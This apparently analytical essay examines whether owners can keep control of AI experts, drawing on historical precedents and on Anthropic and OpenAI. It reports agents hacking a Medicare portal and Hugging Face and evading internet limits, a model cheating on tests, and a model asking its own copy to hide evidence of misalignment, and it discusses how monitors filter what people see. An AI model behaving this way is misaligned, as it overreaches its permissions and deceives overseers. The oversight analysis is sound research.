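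A profession can lose its ability to replace its experts long before experts become hard to find. Suppose a country has 3,500 toxicologists who each work for 35 years, with 100 retiring and 100 beginners replacing them each year. If companies stop hiring beginners, 2,500 toxicologists remain after ten years, and a board that wants a human opinion can still get one easily. After 25 years, 1,000 remain, all in the last decade of their careers. If companies start training beginners again then, and a beginner needs ten years to learn to judge other people's work well, the new toxicologists will be ready just as the last of the old ones retires.

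Companies may already be hiring fewer beginners for work that AI can do. In August 2026, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford University reported that employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers. Interest rates could also explain the gap, because they rose sharply in 2022, just after technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Companies that need to save money often stop hiring beginners before they dismiss anyone, and many technology jobs are highly exposed to AI, so higher rates could produce a similar gap. If AI is the main cause, the gap should also appear in exposed jobs outside technology and last after hiring recovers elsewhere.

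A profession could shrink and still keep owners in control. Thirty toxicologists who could set tests for AI systems and investigate suspicious results might be more useful to a board than 3,000 who repeated what the systems did. But they would have to practise on real cases. The transplant society recommends regular "AI-off" practice, although patients may get worse care on those days if the AI is better than the doctors.

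Institutions can also revive a skill if they act in time. The United States Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation seemed to make it unnecessary. The academy resumed the training in 2015, partly because an enemy might interfere with the satellites, and was able to because instructors who knew the method were still easy to find.

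### Kings, shoguns and landowners

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks history gives owners reason to worry. In a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said that English kings once had absolute power but ended up as figureheads. The aristocracy owned the land and had political connections, yet mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Both groups kept their titles and much of their property. These cases are a warning about AI experts only if the kings and aristocrats lost out because they depended on better-informed agents, and each case has other possible explanations.

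The Merovingian kings of the Franks, who ruled much of what is now France and western Germany, are the closest match to the monarch with an able minister. From the middle of the seventh century, several became king as children, and the mayors of the palace, originally managers of the royal household, ran the kingdom for them. When a king died in 737, the mayor Charles Martel left the throne empty, and in 751 his son Pepin deposed the last Merovingian and took the crown.

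The kings' dependence on their mayors gave the mayors a chance to take the throne, but it was not enough by itself. When an earlier mayor, Grimoald, put his own son on the throne in the 650s, his rivals captured and executed him. Pepin's family succeeded after defeating its rivals in battle and gaining enough land to reward its own soldiers. Much of what we know about the last kings' helplessness comes from writers who served Pepin's descendants and had reason to exaggerate it.

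From the ninth century, Japan's Fujiwara family married its daughters to emperors and then governed as regents, often for its own young grandsons. This is better evidence for Duvenaud's worry than a military takeover would be, since the Fujiwara had little need of an army and held power mainly because the emperors depended on them. But emperors recovered much of their power after 1068, when an adult whose mother was not a Fujiwara took the throne. Unlike Cotra's eight-year-old heir, he had his own allies.

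The warriors who came later were harder to remove. Minamoto no Yoritomo won a civil war in 1185 and became shogun, or military ruler, in 1192. The retired emperor Go-Toba tried to overthrow the shogun's government in 1221, lost and went into exile. The emperor Go-Daigo brought it down in 1333 with the help of the general Ashikaga Takauji. Takauji soon drove him from the capital and became shogun himself. Force decided these contests, but Go-Daigo also had the board's problem with replacements, because he could remove one warrior government only by relying on another warrior.

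In Britain, money mattered more than information. After the wars and depositions of the seventeenth century, kings could not pay for an army or a government without Parliament. In 1834 William IV dismissed Lord Melbourne's government and appointed Robert Peel. William had a reason and a capable replacement, and everyone obeyed his order. But Peel could not win a majority in the House of Commons, and within months the king had to take Melbourne back. William understood his ministers perfectly well, but he could not fund a government against the opposition of Parliament, which competed with him for power and controlled his revenue.

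European landowners lost influence because most of the new wealth came from factories and railways, and owning farmland gave them no share in those. A landowner who invested in established businesses to keep up would still have missed many of the fastest-growing companies. Wider voting rights then weakened landowners' hold on politics. Cheating by estate managers, if it happened, did not cause their decline.

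People who draw on this case argue that if any share of new wealth goes to outsiders, the old owners eventually end up with almost nothing. How long that takes depends heavily on the size of the share. If landowners started with everything and lost 10% of their share in each generation, they would fall below half after seven generations. If they lost 1%, it would take 69. With rapid growth, each of these losses could take much less time than a human generation. The danger for the drug company's shareholders is that they would keep full control of a company that no longer mattered much.

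### How far the precedents reach

A participant in the debate between Davidson and Kulveit objected that English kings gave up power under threat. This suggests owners are safer than kings as long as their AI experts command no soldiers and courts enforce the owners' rights. The objection is less reassuring about governments that use AI to run their armies and police.

People also object that many aristocratic heirs are still rich. Some are, but the British dukes who kept their estates are easier to notice than the Russian nobles who lost everything in 1917. And a duke who lives comfortably on his rents may have no more say over the country than his tenants do. Duvenaud is tentative about property. He told Wiblin that people might keep collecting some small rent forever but would be in a very vulnerable position.

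The human agents also had ambitions. Pepin wanted a crown for his family, and Takauji wanted to be shogun. An AI system may have no such ambitions, and would then leave when the board dismissed it. The board would still need to notice a reason to dismiss it and find a better replacement, and the AI's lack of ambition would make neither easier. An AI system that pursued its own aims would be more like the mayors, except that copies of one model might all be on the same side, whereas Grimoald had rival nobles who could stop him.

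Some rulers did keep control of experts who knew more than they did. Louis XIV of France was 22 in 1661, when his chief minister died and he announced that he would govern without a new one. Nicolas Fouquet managed his finances, understood them far better than he did, and had borrowed heavily on the crown's behalf. Louis learned what was wrong from Jean-Baptiste Colbert, another finance expert, who wanted Fouquet's power. Louis persuaded Fouquet to sell a legal office that might have protected him from prosecution. In September, his musketeers arrested Fouquet far from Paris, and Colbert took over the finances.

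Louis knew at most a little more about public finance than William IV did, and probably less. But Fouquet's rival Colbert was well informed, gained by telling Louis the truth, and could do Fouquet's job. Louis had also made the arrest less risky before ordering it, and the soldiers answered to him. A board could imitate much of this by giving a second AI supplier a reason to expose the first one's mistakes and by keeping control of the bank accounts and servers. Finding an equivalent of Colbert would be harder if every available AI system had the same faults as the one the board wanted to remove.

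Classical Athens shows that a large body of laypeople can do this too. The Athenians chose most officials by lot but elected their generals, because war needed skill. Generals served one-year terms, and officials had to account for their conduct when they left office. In 430 BC the citizens removed Pericles, their most experienced general, and fined him, then elected him again the following year. They could risk removing him, even if it was a mistake, because they had other generals and because citizens made up much of the army that a general would have needed to defy them. A board could copy the fixed terms by letting every contract for an AI expert lapse unless the directors voted to renew it. But the vote would become a formality if the company could not operate for a month without the system.

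## AI companies as a test case

Anthropic and OpenAI are closer than most large companies to replacing all their human experts with AI, though no large company has done so yet. Both use their own models, such as Anthropic's Claude, for much of the work of building the next ones. Both are Delaware corporations with human investors and directors. If AI experts weaken owners' and directors' control, early signs should appear at these two companies.

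Control, as Chin and colleagues use the term, requires that a principal can set and change goals, can see what is happening and step in, has enough capacity to respond, and has subordinates whose aims are close enough to her own. How well AI companies meet these conditions depends on whether the principal is a researcher delegating one task, a head of research, an investor or a government.

### How much of the research AI does

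Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale, which runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none had reached level 5. "Leads" is therefore weaker than it sounds, and describes something like an experienced chemist whose manager chooses the problem and checks in from time to time.

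OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research department used 3.1 eight-hour days of AI work for every day of human work. Before June, the AI total was lower than the human total. AI work is measured by running time, so an agent that spends a day on a hopeless approach counts as much as one that spends a day solving the problem.

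OpenAI also states that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to release a system. High-level planning makes up a tiny share of the text its agents produce, but this is weak evidence of who decides. The amount of text doesn't reflect the importance of a decision, since abandoning a line of research can take one sentence while pursuing it takes perhaps a million lines of code.

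All these figures come from the companies themselves, and partly from their AI systems. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether its agents had succeeded, though only on tasks whose real outcome it could find. Anthropic says it used its own models to make the ratings behind the 26%. An Anthropic director who wants to know how much of the company's research Claude leads therefore relies on Claude's ratings. Anthropic's researchers could check these by rating a few hundred cases by hand, but outsiders can't because they don't have the records.

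METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI models, did see some records during an 11-week study of Anthropic, and published its findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, mostly because of AI. Human researchers remained in control of the process and used AI mainly as an assistant, but METR saw signs that work done entirely by AI would soon matter more.

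### A researcher with one task

OpenAI's researchers can apparently still follow much of what their agents do. The agents' success rate rose between January and July, but a person had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that were four to eight hours long. Someone who could not judge the work would have had trouble knowing when to step in. The drug company's directors, for instance, could not have corrected their toxicologists halfway through a study.

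But an agent can also pursue a goal in ways its principal never wanted. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicine when a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, blocked its request for some information. The agent got around the block and reached non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of public models, so customers' agents may behave better.

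### The people who run the research

OpenAI's leaders have stopped their own research several times. In July 2026, the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. After discovering this, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some of its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

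In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to an agent that had evaded limits on its internet access, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. Later that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

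These pauses are better evidence of human control than any statement that people are in charge, because they delayed work the company wanted to do. The leaders got the change they wanted, and they had most of what a board needs to dismiss its experts, including human staff who would carry out the order. But the pauses do not show whether an AI system that tried to keep running could have prevented them.

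The leaders also needed someone to give them a reason to act. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. This was what McCubbins and Schwartz call "fire-alarm" oversight, in which outsiders alert those in charge to a problem, and it worked because Hugging Face noticed the attack.

An order can also control one project while barely changing a company's research as a whole. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work on a new model, Astra, because it might have dangerous hacking abilities. Over the next week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Researchers moved much of it to other models, whose allocation rose by 17.2%. That increase offset about 85% of the drop, which implies that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI's leaders aimed to control the work on Astra, and they did. Restricting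 one model would have done little to slow research as a whole if they had wanted that.

Leaders have to see what their agents are doing to know when to step in, but there are too many agents for people to watch. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action before it is taken. That month it blocked more than 20,000 actions, or about one in 47,000. Another system reviews what the agents have done and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. Software reviews those again and selects about 50, or one in 2,000, to pass on to people.

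This may be a sensible use of scarce attention, but it gives the monitors a form of agenda control. People could test the monitors by also reading a random sample of the transcripts the monitors let through, much as a human toxicologist could sample the AI scientists' reports.

Human checking also slows the companies down. By June 2026, Claude wrote about 80% of Anthropic's code, and human review had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Suppose a change to a program takes four hours to write and one to review. If AI cuts the writing to 24 minutes, the whole job takes 84 minutes instead of 300, and review takes up 60 of those 84. Even instant writing would save only another 24 minutes. A company that wants to go faster then gains most by automating the review, the step that lets people see what the AI wrote.

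Researchers at OpenAI are asking one another for less technical help. Fewer attend the sessions where colleagues used to solve their problems, and one team has stopped holding them. That frees experts for other work but also gives them fewer chances to practise and to hear what is going wrong elsewhere in the company.

### Directors and investors

Directors deciding whether to release a model need to know what it can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by estimating its time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. But the model often cheated by exploiting faults in the test or using methods the task ruled out, and the result depended on how METR scored those attempts.

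| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR considered none of these numbers robust. It still judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals, based partly on the general trend and partly on other test scores that OpenAI supplied. Tests with known answers should be one of an owner's best checks on AI experts, but in this case even professional testers had to rely partly on the developer's figures.

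METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported its model's cheating, because this meant OpenAI would probably also notice something worse. METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. In one type of incident that OpenAI reported, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. A clean test result is therefore less useful to directors than a bad one, because it may mean either that the model behaves well or that it hides its misconduct well. METR thinks outsiders can tell which is true only with deep access to a company's internal systems.

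The staff's impressions are not much more reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, but METR estimated that the company's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before. Both could be true if the remaining human steps slow everything else down, as in the example of code review, but people may also overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had already concluded in May that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusions about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey. METR criticized the survey's small sample and wording, and pointed out that it is known to be difficult to get accurate answers to such questions.

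Investors know less than directors. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful before METR's November report came out, so the public has to trust METR's judgement more than usual. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might show rivals how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, and the second is about safety. But Anthropic is preparing to sell shares on the stock market, and the buyers will be in much the same position as the drug company's shareholders.

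They will also have to trust the company to decide when it has crossed its own thresholds. Ajeya Cotra, who came up with the analogy of the eight-year-old heir and now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes her in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as basing this on METR's report and the policy's text. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own assessment.

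### Governments and the public

The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach almost three months after it happened. Documents released by the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) summarises, show where the time went:

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | |
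| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 29 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in an inbox for tips from the public | 1 |

The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. The delays after 12 August were ordinary human slowness, which OpenAI and the agency could avoid next time without understanding AI any better. The first 54 days are more worrying for anyone who has to oversee AI agents, because neither OpenAI nor the agency noticed the intrusion. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed billions of past agent runs after the Hugging Face attack. If Hugging Face had not noticed that attack, OpenAI might have taken much longer to look.

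Australia responded with a taskforce and a forensic investigation. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), the prime minister expressed his "extreme concern" to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The government can write new laws, and the incident has strengthened its case for an AI safety bill in 2027. But it could not intervene while the agent was running, and it learned what had happened from the company responsible.

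OpenAI writes that decisions about self-improving AI should depend on informed democratic choices. At present, AI companies largely decide what information is available for those choices. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under an agreement that gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information. METR did not change its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but warned that the public should not mistake the evaluation for "robust formal oversight". Anthropic plans to go further by embedding evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This would give them the direct access to evidence that an auditor needs, but a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can usually ask them to leave.

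Even a company's leader may be unable to choose the pace of research. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for the industry to slow down while METR was finding that Anthropic had sped up. He could order Anthropic to slow down, but its rivals might then overtake it. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' claim that competition can lead people to outcomes that none of them wants, although he may prefer a fast Anthropic to a slow one as long as others are racing.

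### Owners who know how the work is done

The people who run Anthropic and OpenAI know much more about AI than most people who direct institutions. Many of them built earlier models. They can read the code, repeat an experiment and retrain a model that misbehaves, none of which a hospital board could do with a system it rents. Their success in directing AI researchers is therefore weak evidence that other owners would succeed. Their failures are stronger evidence that other owners would struggle. One developer took nearly eight weeks to discover what its agent had done, and a hospital might never have noticed. However, AI developers should expect more incidents because they run far more agents than a hospital would, and some of those agents lack the safeguards of released products.

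People at both companies also still do much of the checking. Until an area of Anthropic's research reaches level 5, the company cannot show what happens to control once no human reviewers remain. A more informative test would be whether the research could continue without AI. OpenAI's September pause came closer to that test than the summer one because it also covered the use of the company's most capable models as agents, but researchers could still use less capable models.
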